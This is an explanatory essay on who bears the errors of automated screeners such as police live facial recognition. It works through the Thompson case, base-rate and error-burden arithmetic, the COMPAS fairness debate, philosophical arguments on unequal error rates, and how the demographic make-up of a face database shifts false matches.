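# How the searched population decides who bears an automated screener's errors

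## What a screener searches and the ways it can be wrong

An automated screener is a computer system that searches many cases (faces in a street, names on a passenger list, benefit claims, online posts) and flags a few for a person to examine or for automatic action. Police forces, banks, welfare agencies and internet platforms all use them. Every screener makes mistakes, which can lead police to stop the wrong passer-by or an agency to cut off an eligible claimant's payments. Who bears these mistakes depends partly on how accurate the software is for different kinds of people, and partly on whom the operator chooses to scan, how often, and which stored records it compares them with. Those choices can concentrate errors on one group even when the software is equally accurate for everybody.

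### A police camera near London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a youth violence charity, walked past a live facial recognition camera that London's Metropolitan Police were running near London Bridge station. The software matched his face to a photograph of his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on Thompson's later challenge to the force's policy, records that the officers doubted he was the man they wanted. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. A picture of his passport on his phone helped to confirm who he was.

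Most other screeners have the same parts as this one, under various names. The *scanned population* is everyone who walks through the patch of pavement where the camera gets usable images. The *reference list* is a watchlist that the police compile for each deployment; the lists averaged about 15,500 entries in the eight months from September 2024. Each face the camera captures becomes a *probe*, a single image that the software converts into numbers and compares with the entries on the list to produce similarity scores. If a score passes the *threshold*, which was 0.6 that February and has been 0.64 since late July 2024, the software raises a *flag*, which the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls an "alert". An officer then carries out *human review* by looking at the two images and deciding whether to approach the person. If no score is high enough, the software deletes the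 face data immediately.

Human review is less strict than it sounds. Under the force's policy since September 2024, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or a detention, but officers are generally expected to go and speak to the person.

Much of what happened to Thompson followed from two decisions the police made before he came into view: where to put the camera and whom to put on the watchlist. Under the current policy, most of the argument about where to put cameras concerns "crime hotspots". To find them, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner and scores each on the number of crimes, the harm those crimes did and the number of days on which they happened. Hexagons in the top quarter for their command area qualify. People who live or work in a hotspot will tend to pass more cameras. Thompson's resemblance to his brother could harm him only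 once his brother's photograph was on the watchlist. A photograph on the list can also affect a whole group of people, and the College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance warns that young children may draw more false alerts if the list contains an image of a young person.

### Matching against a list, or scoring a case alone

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of 189 algorithms for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two technologies that press coverage had confused. Face recognition compares two samples to determine whether they come from the same person, so the age, sex and race of both people affect the result. Face classification estimates a characteristic, such as the person's sex, from a single sample.

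Some screeners, such as a watchlist camera or a system that checks travellers' names against a register of suspects, match each case against a list. Others score each case alone. A fraud model rates a benefit claim on the features of that claim, and a content filter rates a message on its words. These screeners have no reference list, so the only population they search is the one they scan.

Each entry on a watchlist adds another chance of error through coincidental resemblance. The *false match rate* is the chance that one comparison between two different people scores as a match. The *false positive identification rate* is the chance that a search for someone who is not on the list returns at least one match. Holgate and Farbey report that when the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's software at a threshold of 0.6, the false positive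 identification rate was 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 and 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Both results fit a false match rate of roughly 1 in 60 million per comparison, multiplied by the number of comparisons. But Grother and colleagues found several algorithms whose false positive identification rate hardly changed as the list grew.

### Who bears a false match

When police use a live camera to look for people on a watchlist, the passer-by bears the error of a false match, because officers can only stop whoever is in front of them. The person on the watchlist is somewhere else, and the police want to find them anyway.

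Police also search the other way round. An investigator runs a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera or a bus, against the Police National Database, which holds photographs that British forces take of people in custody. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system, the database has about 19 million searchable images, and forces make around 25,000 searches a month. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, a trained operator looks through them, and an investigating officer checks whatever the operator passes on.

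Here a false match does not harm the person in the probe image, and it helps them if they committed the crime. It harms someone whose photograph is in the database, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the full report on the same test, points out. That person may be nowhere near the scene. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* revealed that Alvi Choudhury was arrested for a burglary 100 miles away. His photograph was in the database because of an earlier arrest that led to no charges, his solicitor writes in Gould (2026), *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See*, and police may keep such photographs indefinitely. Human review did not prevent his arrest. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the force, responding to a complaint of racial profiling,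 said officers had assessed the images themselves before arresting him.

The two uses therefore put different people at risk. People can lower their risk from a live camera by taking another street. But anyone whose custody photograph is on file is included, without knowing it, in every search of the whole database. Someone with no photograph there cannot be returned as a match, so the group to worry about in a stored-photo search is the one whose members fill the reference list.

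Some searches of this kind run with no threshold. The software returns the closest faces, perhaps fifty, whether or not the right person is among them. Grother and colleagues note that the false positive identification rate is then 100% by construction, since any search for someone who isn't in the database still returns candidates. Whether anyone is wrongly identified then depends on the people who review the results.

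### Counting the errors

A screener can flag someone it is not meant to find, which is a *false positive*, or miss someone it is meant to find, which is a *false negative*. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, which used about 180,000 stored photographs, a threshold of 0.9 produced no false positives and found 91.9% of the people who were in the database. At 0.8, the software found 99.0% of them, but 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the database returned a match. At 0.7, it found 99.8%, and the false positive rate rose to 32.6%.

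False negatives are hard to count outside a laboratory, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, the only way to measure them on the street is to put police staff or other known people on a test watchlist and send them through the crowd.

The invented figures below illustrate the remaining terms. They describe one year of police cameras in two districts, and assume that the software performs identically in both and that only residents pass the cameras. The error rate is far higher than that of a good modern system, to keep the counts readable.

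| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Residents not on the watchlist | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Residents on the watchlist | 10 | 50 |
| Scans per resident | 2 | 20 |
| Scans of people not on the list | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| False positives | 20 | 200 |
| Scans of people on the list | 20 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 900 |
| False negatives | 2 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of scanned cases that are what the screener looks for, about 0.1% in Northside and 0.5% in Southside. *Exposure* is the number of times a member of the group is scanned in the period, 2 in Northside and 20 in Southside. Exposure can rise quickly with fixed cameras, which the Metropolitan Police planned to install across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*. A commuter scanned by one of them twice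 each working day would have an exposure of more than 400 a year.

"The error rate" can be measured per search, per flag or per resident. Per search, the two districts are equal. The *false positive rate*, the share of innocent cases that the screener flags, is 1 in 1,000 in each. Per flag, Northside does worse, with 20 of its 38 flags wrong (53%), compared with 200 of 1,100 in Southside (18%). The usual measure is *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, which is 47% in Northside and 82% in Southside. Precision drops when the base rate is low, even with an accurate screener. Per resident, Southside does worse, with about 20 false flags a year for every 1,000 residents, compared with about 2 in Northside. This is the *error burden*, and its denominator includes everyone in the group, even people who never went near a camera.

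Better software for Southside would not necessarily change that last comparison either. If it halved Southside's false positive rate while Northside's stayed the same, Southside would have the more accurate screener by the per-search measure but would still have 100 false flags to Northside's 20.

Which of these figures to use depends on the decision, and none of them is the true error rate. An officer who has just received an alert needs precision to decide whether to believe it. Someone choosing between two products needs the rate per search. A district that wants to know how much the cameras harm its innocent residents needs the error burden, which nobody can work out from the other two figures without knowing exposure.

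Official sources mix these denominators. The Metropolitan Police's false alerts from January to early September 2024 amounted to one for every 33,435 faces, or 2.1% of all alerts. A briefing by POST, the science office of the UK Parliament, reports that Black women had the highest percentage of false positives in a test of the database software, at 9.9%. That figure, from the National Physical Laboratory, is per search: at a threshold of 0.8, 9.9% of searches using a photograph of a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody, compared with 0.1% for White women. A reader could easily mistake the 9.9% for Black women's share of all false matches, which also depends on whose pictures the police submit and whose they hold.

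The National Physical Laboratory and the College of Policing calculate the false positive identification rate differently. The laboratory divides false positives by the number of searches involving people who are not on the watchlist, while the College divides them by the number of people who pass the camera. The difference is tiny in practice because hardly anyone in a street is on a watchlist.

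An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors fall repeatedly on the same people. A camera with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 may still flag a man who looks like his wanted brother again and again, for as long as the brother stays on the list. Two hundred false flags could therefore mean two hundred people flagged once each, or a much smaller number flagged repeatedly on their way to the station.

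### Correct flags and unequal scrutiny

A screener can also harm a group without making mistakes about it. In the table, the screener correctly flags a person on the watchlist 1.8 times a year in Northside and 18 times a year in Southside. The difference comes entirely from how often the cameras scan each district, and each correct flag raises the precision figure.

A correct flag can lead police to stop somewho is not a fugitive. The British government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes how live cameras picked out registered sex offenders over many months. Police stopped each one to check whether they were obeying their conditions, and arrested more than 100 for breaking them. Offenders who were obeying their conditions were correctly identified and still stopped in the street. People may well think this is justified in this case. But being checked is a separate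 burden from being mistaken for someone else, and raising the threshold or buying better software will not spread it more evenly.

A scan that produces no flag ranks below that. In an earlier case about cameras in South Wales, the Court of Appeal held that the effect on the privacy of someone who walks past, is not on the list and is not stopped is negligible. According to Holgate and Farbey's summary, it added that this effect does not gain weight because other people are in the same position. That reasoning covers many people being scanned, but it doesn't obviously cover one person being scanned every day, which is what exposure measures. Thompson told the High Court of a related worry, that the police often place the cameras where larger Black communities live. The judges upheld the policy in April 2026, in a ruling that the claimants planned to appeal, but they only had to decide whether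 the policy left individual officers too much discretion. The claimants had raised no issue under the equality duty that binds public bodies, so the court did not rule on whether the scanning falls unequally.

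## Base-rate arithmetic and each group's share of false flags

Even if a screener clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent people it scans, most of the people it flags can still be innocent. This happens when targets are so rare that the innocent people it wrongly flags outnumber the targets it catches. Doing the same calculation for each group gives that group's share of the false flags.

### How often a flag is right

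Suppose a screener runs one million searches in a year, and 100 of them involve somebody it is meant to find. Its *sensitivity*, the share of those targets that it flags, is 90%, and its false positive rate is 0.1%. It correctly flags 90 cases. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 innocent cases. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are right, a precision of about 8%. In general:

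precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all searches that end in a correct flag, and the denominator is that share plus the share that end in a false flag.

Better detection would hardly help here. A screener that found all 100 targets would still raise about 1,000 false flags, and its precision would be 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help a great deal, since there would then be only 100 false flags to set against the 90 correct ones, a precision of 47%. But the operator could get the same 47% from the original screener by searching a pool with ten times as many targets in it. Written as odds, the formula separates these two causes:

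odds that a flag is right = odds that a case is a target × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

In the example, the odds that a case is a target are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 900, which still leaves about eleven false flags for every correct one. The starting odds depend on whom the operator scans. The multiplier depends mostly on the screener, although the make-up of a reference list also affects how often innocent people resemble somebody on it.

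Whether 8% is good enough depends on what follows a flag. An 8% chance of being right might justify a second look at a photograph, but it would be a poor reason to jail someone. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a paediatrician who recommended rabies shots for a baby after a bat got into the house. The doctor thought infection very unlikely, but untreated rabies is fatal.

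### Each group's error burden

A group's error burden also depends on how often the operator scans its members:

error burden = exposure × innocent share × false positive rate

Exposure here is an average over all members of the group. The innocent share is the proportion of the group's scans that involve people the screener is not looking for, which equals one minus the base rate.

In an invented city of one million people, cameras scan each of the 100,000 members of group A ten times a year and each of the 900,000 members of group B once. For each group, the false positive rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90%, and one scan in 10,000 is of a target.

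| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Scans per member | 10 | 1 |
| Total scans | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | about 900 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 81 |
| Precision | 8% | 8% |
| False flags per 1,000 members | 10 | 1 |
| Share of the population | 10% | 90% |
| Share of all false flags | 53% | 47% |

Group A is a tenth of the city but receives more than half of the false flags. When false positive rates are equal, a group's share of the false flags equals its share of the innocent scans, whatever the rate. A new screener with half the false positive rate would cut the false flags to about 500 for A and 450 for everyone else, and A's share would still be 53%. To equalise the burden per person through software alone, the screener would have to be a tenth as likely to wrongly flag a member of A on each scan as it is to wrongly flag anyone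 else.

The innocent share makes almost no difference in this example because it is 99.99% in both groups. It matters where targets are common. If half of a group's scanned cases are targets, only the other half can produce false flags, so the group's burden is half what you would expect from its exposure alone.

An auditor who compared the two groups by precision, false positive rate or false negative rate would find no difference. Each measure is an average over scans or flags, but A is at a disadvantage because its members are scanned more often. If errors fall independently, about 99% of A's innocent members get through the year without a false flag, but they pass ten times as many cameras as members of B.

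### What unequal base rates force

The base rates in that example were equal. When they differ, a tool that is equally precise for each group will usually have unequal error rates. A dispute over COMPAS, an American court tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely police are to arrest them again, made this widely known. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of White defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for either race.

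Both were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they could be, with an identity that any screener must obey:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the group's base rate. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of targets the screener misses, so 1 − FNR is its sensitivity.

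The identity is easier to follow as a count. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of targets for each innocent person. Multiplying it by 1 − FNR, the share of targets that the screener flags, gives the number of correct flags per innocent person. The remaining fraction, (1 − PPV)/PPV, is the number of false flags for each correct one. The product of all three terms is the number of false flags per innocent person, which is the false positive rate.

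Suppose a screener has 50% precision in two groups, so half of its flags are false, and it misses 20% of targets in both. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 10%, it finds 80 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 80 of the 900 innocent people, a false positive rate of 8.9%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 20%, it finds 160 of the 200 targets and wrongly flags 160 of the 800 innocent people, a false positive rate of 20%. The rate is higher because the second group has twice as many false flags spread over fewer innocent people. The operator could lower the second group's rate to 8.9% without lowering precision, but only by missing 64% of its targets.

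Chouldechova reports that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the Broward County data were recorded as reoffending. Putting those base rates and ProPublica's error rates into the identity gives a precision of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, which is close to the parity Northpointe claimed.

When base rates differ, an imperfect screener provably cannot have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates all at once. This does not show that a particular gap in false positive rates is free of prejudice, because the arithmetic holds exactly for both prejudiced and fair screeners. It also does not show that the base rates are right. Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that COMPAS is supposed to measure reoffending but can only measure rearrest, which also depends on where and whom the police patrol.

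The identity also doesn't determine which of the three equalities to give up. For Northside and Southside, both error rates were equal and only precision differed. The identity doesn't include exposure, so two groups can satisfy all three equalities, as A and B do, and still have error burdens that differ by a factor of ten.

Unequal false positive rates have measurable effects on sentencing. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which everyone above the cut-off gets a long sentence and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. With ProPublica's figures and a one-year difference between the sentences, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their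 White counterparts. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept and does not call this difference unfair based on the numbers alone.

### An equal risk for the innocent

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether unequal error rates are unfair. Groups A and B have equal error rates but unequal burdens, so the existing arguments need some adapting before they apply to this case.

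The most promising one for a member of A comes from criminal trials. *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (Di Bello and O'Neil, 2020) starts from the prosecution of two brothers of Hmong ancestry in Minneapolis, after someone delivered a package of opium to their flat in 1992. An expert witness told the jury that 95% of the area's opium smuggling cases involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. An appeal court reversed the convictions because the evidence had encouraged the jury to weigh the brothers' ethnicity. Di Bello and O'Neil think using such evidence is wrong even when the statistics are accurate and the jury gives them the right weight. They argue that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparable charges. Profile evidence can count only against people who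 fit the profile, whereas an eyewitness can misidentify anybody.

To show that unequal risk is itself the problem, they imagine a state that gives college graduates twelve jurors and everyone else six, because guilty people without a degree reoffend more often and letting them go does more harm. Even if the state gave everyone's interests equal weight, innocent defendants without a degree would still have grounds for complaint.

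The risk in question is the probability that an innocent defendant is convicted, which is the false positive rate of a trial. On each scan, innocent members of A and B run the same risk, so by that measure nobody's right is infringed. Over a year, the risk is ten times higher for an innocent member of A. Which risk counts depends on whether the procedure is a single scan or a year of scans. The boundary is obvious for a trial, because a defendant is normally tried once on a charge, but it is less clear for a network of cameras that scans the same commuter every morning.

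Di Bello and O'Neil consider something close to exposure. People who live in high-crime areas are near crime scenes more often, so eyewitnesses will misidentify them more often, even if witnesses are equally reliable everywhere. Di Bello and O'Neil answer that this need not lead to more wrongful convictions, because evidence that often implicates innocent people of a certain kind is weaker evidence against them, and a rational jury will discount it.

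The answer works only partly for group A. Suppose an investigator knows only that the screener flagged someone at some point in the year. In group A, where each person is scanned ten times, that happens to nearly all targets and, if errors are independent, to about 1% of innocent people. In group B, it happens to 90% of targets and 0.1% of innocent people. The investigator should therefore give the flag about a ninth as much weight for a member of A as for a member of B. But an officer beside the camera sees one flag from one scan, which is equally good evidence in either group, and has no reason to discount it. Officers will therefore wrongly stop members of A ten times as often as members of B, and a court that later weighs the evidence correctly cannot undo those stops.

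Di Bello and O'Neil limit their conclusion to trials and leave the question of police stops open. They suggest that an unequal risk of being stopped might be in the overall interest of innocent people in the more heavily policed group if the policing also protects them from crime. This reasoning doesn't apply to innocent defendants, because by the time of trial the only risk they face is conviction.

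One of the two has since found the principle too broad. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) give the example of a burglar who leaves footprints in a US men's size 10. Only innocent people with size 10 feet then risk a wrongful conviction, which seems fair. Their revised principle forbids uneven risks of error only when people bear them because of a protected or socially salient characteristic, such as race or class.

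For group A, the answer then depends on why the cameras scan its members ten times. If A consists of people who happen to change trains at a busy station, they are like the people with size 10 feet. If the police chose the sites because members of A live there, membership in A directly causes the extra risk. The most likely real case lies between these. Police choose sites by recorded crime, and discrimination in jobs and housing has concentrated A's members in places where crime is high. Di Bello and colleagues describe a similar causal path when a court relies on low income and childhood exposure to violence, both of which discrimination makes more common among minorities. However, they write only about trials and do not claim that the principle applies to other uses of algorithms.

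The same paper describes how the pool of defendants can hide a decision-maker's bias. A jury convicts Black defendants more readily than White defendants on the same evidence. Biased prosecutors also charge Black people on weak evidence and White people only on strong evidence. The Black defendants therefore include many who are plainly innocent and easily acquitted, which lowers their false conviction rate.

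Suppose a jury convicts 10 of 100 innocent White defendants and 20 of 100 innocent Black defendants when the evidence against them is middling. It also tries another 100 innocent Black defendants against whom there is hardly any evidence, and convicts none. Including these cases lowers the false conviction rate for Black defendants from 20% to 10%, the same as for White defendants. But the jury is still twice as harsh towards Black defendants when the evidence is the same, and has wrongly convicted twice as many of them. Equal false positive rates can therefore result from over-scanning one group, because each easy innocent case an operator adds to the pool lowers that group's rate without preventing any false flags.

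### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman defends comparing error rates, but she makes a weaker claim for the comparison than is usual in popular discussion. She starts with a hypothetical disease test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, test positive | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, test positive | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, test negative | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, test negative | 14 | 57 |

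About three in four positive results are correct in each group. But the test wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens, compared with 8% of healthy Blues, and it misses 9% of sick Greens, compared with 58% of sick Blues.

In Hellman's view, equal precision concerns what a doctor should believe about a patient who has tested positive. Fairness has more to do with what people then do, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, while airport security accepts many pointless searches to avoid missing one bomb. A society that applied the courts' standard to White defendants and the airport's standard to Black defendants would be discriminating. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, and treats a difference between protected groups as a sign that someone may be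 weighing errors differently for each group.

An unequal ratio is only a sign of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on who enters the pool. If police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, one would expect far more acquittals per conviction than if they arrested only strong suspects, even if the courts applied the same standards. Hellman thinks an unequal ratio still creates a duty to investigate. The data may be biased, as arrest records often are. Or they may be accurate but reflect an old injustice that the tool then perpetuates, as when it gives people worse scores for leaving school early even though the schools open to them were bad.

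This warning sign does not appear for groups A and B. The false positive rate is 0.1% and the false negative rate 10% in both, so the ratios are identical. Some related proposals also give no reason to call the screener unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. The screener is equally accurate for A and B, so it does not meet this condition.

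Hellman's reasons apply to more than the ratio measures. If the cameras are placed according to arrest records, and those records reflect years of heavy policing in A's neighbourhoods, then A's tenfold exposure extends an earlier injustice in the way that worries her. But she sets out to compare the people an algorithm scores, and showing A's position requires counting all members of each group and how often each was scored.

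### The case against comparing error rates

Long thinks unequal false positive rates, in themselves, have nothing to do with fairness. His main example is a course with two discussion sections, in which every paper deserves either a top grade or a lower one. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve the top grade and 10 the lower. In Section 2, 10 deserve the top grade and 20 the lower. The marker applies the same criteria to every paper and is right 80% of the time when giving a lower grade.

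In Section 1, 10 students receive the lower grade, 2 of them by mistake, so 10% of the 20 students who deserved the higher grade are graded wrongly. In Section 2, 20 students receive the lower grade, 4 of them by mistake, so 40% of the 10 who deserved the higher grade are graded wrongly. One of those four, whom Long calls Filbert, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to be graded wrongly.

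Filbert can complain that his grade is wrong, but he has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, where the same marker would have read the same paper in the same way. Long argues from this that an inequality between groups gives people no complaint of unfairness between groups if it gives them no reason to prefer being in the other group. He adds that equalising the rates would require the marker to raise grades in Section 2, or lower them in Section 1, for reasons unrelated to anyone's work. In other settings, equalising the rates would do harm. For example, if a court used COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher score from Black applicants than from White ones.

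Long argues that Filbert did not run a higher risk just because he was one of the deserving students in Section 2, since the section's rate was not his personal risk. If the same criteria produced both sections' rates, and the difference was not due to chance, the deserving papers in Section 2 must have looked weaker on average than those in Section 1. Filbert's risk depended on how his own paper looked, so moving to Section 1 would not have changed it.

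Unlike Filbert, a member of group A has reason to mind the inequality, because moving to B would cut the expected number of false flags from one in a hundred years to one in a thousand, with no change to the person's face or the software. Long's argument defends inequalities that nobody has reason to mind, so it doesn't cover this one. Having reason to mind an inequality doesn't make it unfair, because people can want to be in another group without anyone having wronged them. But an operator cannot use Filbert's case to answer a complaint about exposure to false flags.

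Long's own theory of fairness can even support the complaint. He holds that a fair procedure weighs the harm of each kind of error properly and sets its threshold to match. In the simplest version, someone should act on a flag only if the chance that it is right exceeds

harm of a false flag ÷ (harm of a false flag + benefit of a correct one)

Suppose a correct stop does 19 times as much good as a wrongful stop does harm. The threshold for acting on a flag is then a 1 in 20 (5%) chance that it is right, so officers should act on flags that are right 8% of the time. Long accepts that wrongful stops may do more harm in a community that already suffers many of them. If that doubles the harm of each wrongful stop in group A, the threshold for A rises to 2 in 21 (9.5%), and officers should not act on the same flags. On these figures, fairness would require a higher threshold for A than for B because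 of the greater burden on A, even though the error rates are equal.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further than Long and argues that unequal error rates can be harmless even when base rates are the same. He imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person goes at random into one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

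| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| People and their coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |

No better method of prediction exists, and a person's room doesn't affect their prediction. The error rates differ only because the coins in the second room have closer to even odds. Hedden considers this predictor perfectly fair, yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical measures of fairness he tests. The one it satisfies is calibration within groups, which requires each risk score to match the actual probability of the predicted outcome in every group.

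Critics have mostly objected that the coin examples are too unlike predictions about people. Di Bello and colleagues share the intuition and note that Long's sections and Hedden's rooms are random groupings with no social meaning. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu doubts that even calibration makes a score mean the same thing across groups, because people belong to many groups at once and an imperfect score cannot meet that standard for all of them.

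Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, influences what happens to people and which features they have, and that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. He claims only that unequal error rates don't in themselves amount to unfairness, which seems right.

Hedden's example also has each person appear only once. Suppose each wrong prediction of heads costs the person a pound, so the first room can expect to lose £3 in one round and the second £4. If the organiser plays ten rounds in the first room and one in the second, the first room can expect to lose £30 and the second £4, even though the first has the lower false positive rate. The predictor is as fair as before, but the people in the first room would have reason to complain. Hedden's view allows for this, since he holds that when a fair algorithm has unfair effects, the fault may lie in the surrounding conditions or in how people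 use it. Groups A and B would satisfy all eleven of his measures if their scores had the same distribution on each scan, even if one group were scanned more often, because none of the measures includes the number of scans.

### Defending unequal exposure

Scanning A ten times as often therefore needs a defence that does not rest on equal error rates. The usual one is that the scanning benefits A. Di Bello and O'Neil describe it as an argument for police profiling. If the guilty members of a group mainly harm its innocent members, the innocent may gain more in safety than they lose in mistaken stops. In the example, the cameras produce 0.9 correct flags per 1,000 members of A and 0.09 per 1,000 members of B. If the victims of these crimes are in A, its members get ten times as much protection as members of B, along with ten times as many false flags per person.

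That is an empirical claim that needs checking. Di Bello and O'Neil cite writers who doubt that innocent Black Americans benefit overall from racial profiling, and note that stops tend to be more humiliating for people in groups that already face stereotyping. Equal precision doesn't settle the claim either. Both groups have eleven false flags for each correct one, but that ratio doesn't measure who benefits from the correct flags.

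Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare both between and within groups. For A and B, that would mean counting stops, lost hours and prevented crimes per resident, and checking how unevenly they fall within each group.

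Another approach is to make exposure equal. Airports scan every passenger's bag even though passengers do not pose equal risks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this practice as a case where fairness seems to mean ignoring differences in risk. But exposure can be equal at any level. If the cameras scanned everyone in the city ten times, A and B would have the same error burden, but the number of false flags would rise from about 1,900 to about 10,000, with no reduction for A. Scanning everyone once would reduce the total to about 1,000. Group A would have about 900 fewer false flags and 81 fewer correct ones, so the case for scanning A the other nine times depends on whether 81 correct flags justify about 900 false ones.

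## How the make-up of a face database changes who is falsely matched

In the city of groups A and B, we assumed the same false positive rate for everybody. When software compares faces with a stored list, each group's rate depends partly on who is on that list. A person whose group makes up most of the list has more chances to resemble somebody on it. An operator can therefore give two groups very different false positive rates by choosing the list, even if the software tells people apart equally well in both groups.

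### From one comparison to a whole list

Suppose the software compares a passer-by with N people on a list, and the passer-by is none of them. If FMR is the false match rate, the chance that one comparison comes out right is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them come out right is (1 − FMR)^N. The false positive identification rate, or FPIR, is the chance that at least one goes wrong:

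FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When the chance of falsely matching someone against a watchlist is small, it is close to N × FMR, where N is the number of faces on the list and FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison. This is why the Metropolitan Police's software had ten times the rate of false matches with a watchlist ten times as long.

This version uses a single false match rate for every pair of people. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from 2022, replaces it with a table of rates, one for each pair of groups. Let FMR(i, j) be the chance that a comparison between a member of group i and a member of group j produces a false match, and let n(j) be the number of members of group j on the list. For somebody in group i who is not on the list:

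FPIR(i) ≈ FMR(i, 1) × n(1) + FMR(i, 2) × n(2) + …

The sum has one term for each group on the list. When the rates are too large for this shortcut, the exact version multiplies the chances of getting past each group's entries without a false match:

FPIR(i) = 1 − (1 − FMR(i, 1))^n(1) × (1 − FMR(i, 2))^n(2) × …

Among searches for unlisted members of group i, the expected number that end in a false positive is FPIR(i) times the number of such searches. The operator decides how many members of each group are on the list and how often to search for people from that group. The false match rates depend on the software and its threshold.

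The effect of the list's mix depends on the table of rates. If the software were equally likely to confuse any two people, everyone would have the same FPIR whatever the mix. NIST says experts widely consider this true of fingerprints and irises. If the software only confused members of the same group, a group's false positives would be proportional to its number of entries on the list multiplied by its number of searches. A group with twice the entries and twice the searches of another would then have four times the false positives.

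### Why lookalikes tend to come from the same group

Faces are much closer to the second case. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, compared images of 333 volunteers using five commercial face algorithms and one commercial iris algorithm. False matches come from the highest scores between different people, so for each volunteer the researchers looked at the score that only 1% of comparisons with other people exceeded. All five face algorithms, but not the iris algorithm, gave higher scores to pairs of people of the same race and gender, an effect the researchers call "broad homogeneity".

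The likely reason is that people inherit much of the shape of their faces. Average nose shape, for example, differs between men and women and between people of different ancestry. The texture of an iris, by contrast, forms largely by chance during development and differs even between one person's two eyes.

Howard and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores followed race and gender. They used principal component analysis, a method that breaks scores into patterns and ranks them by how much of the variation each explains. For the face algorithms, race and gender accounted for 10% of the variation on average, with a range of 6% to 14%. For the iris algorithm, they accounted for under 2%.

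Even ten per cent can matter, because small shifts in scores have large effects at the top of the range. Suppose scores between different people follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. Raising one group's scores by half a standard deviation would then make false matches within that group about seven times as common.

A later presentation, *Feature Vector Clustering* (Vemury, Howard and Sirotin, 2022), reports that four in five false positives from face recognition involved two people of the same race and gender, whereas iris errors were random with respect to both. It also reports that NIST found the same clustering in all 138 algorithms it examined. But NIST also found significant rates of false matches between males and females among people aged about 12 to 20.

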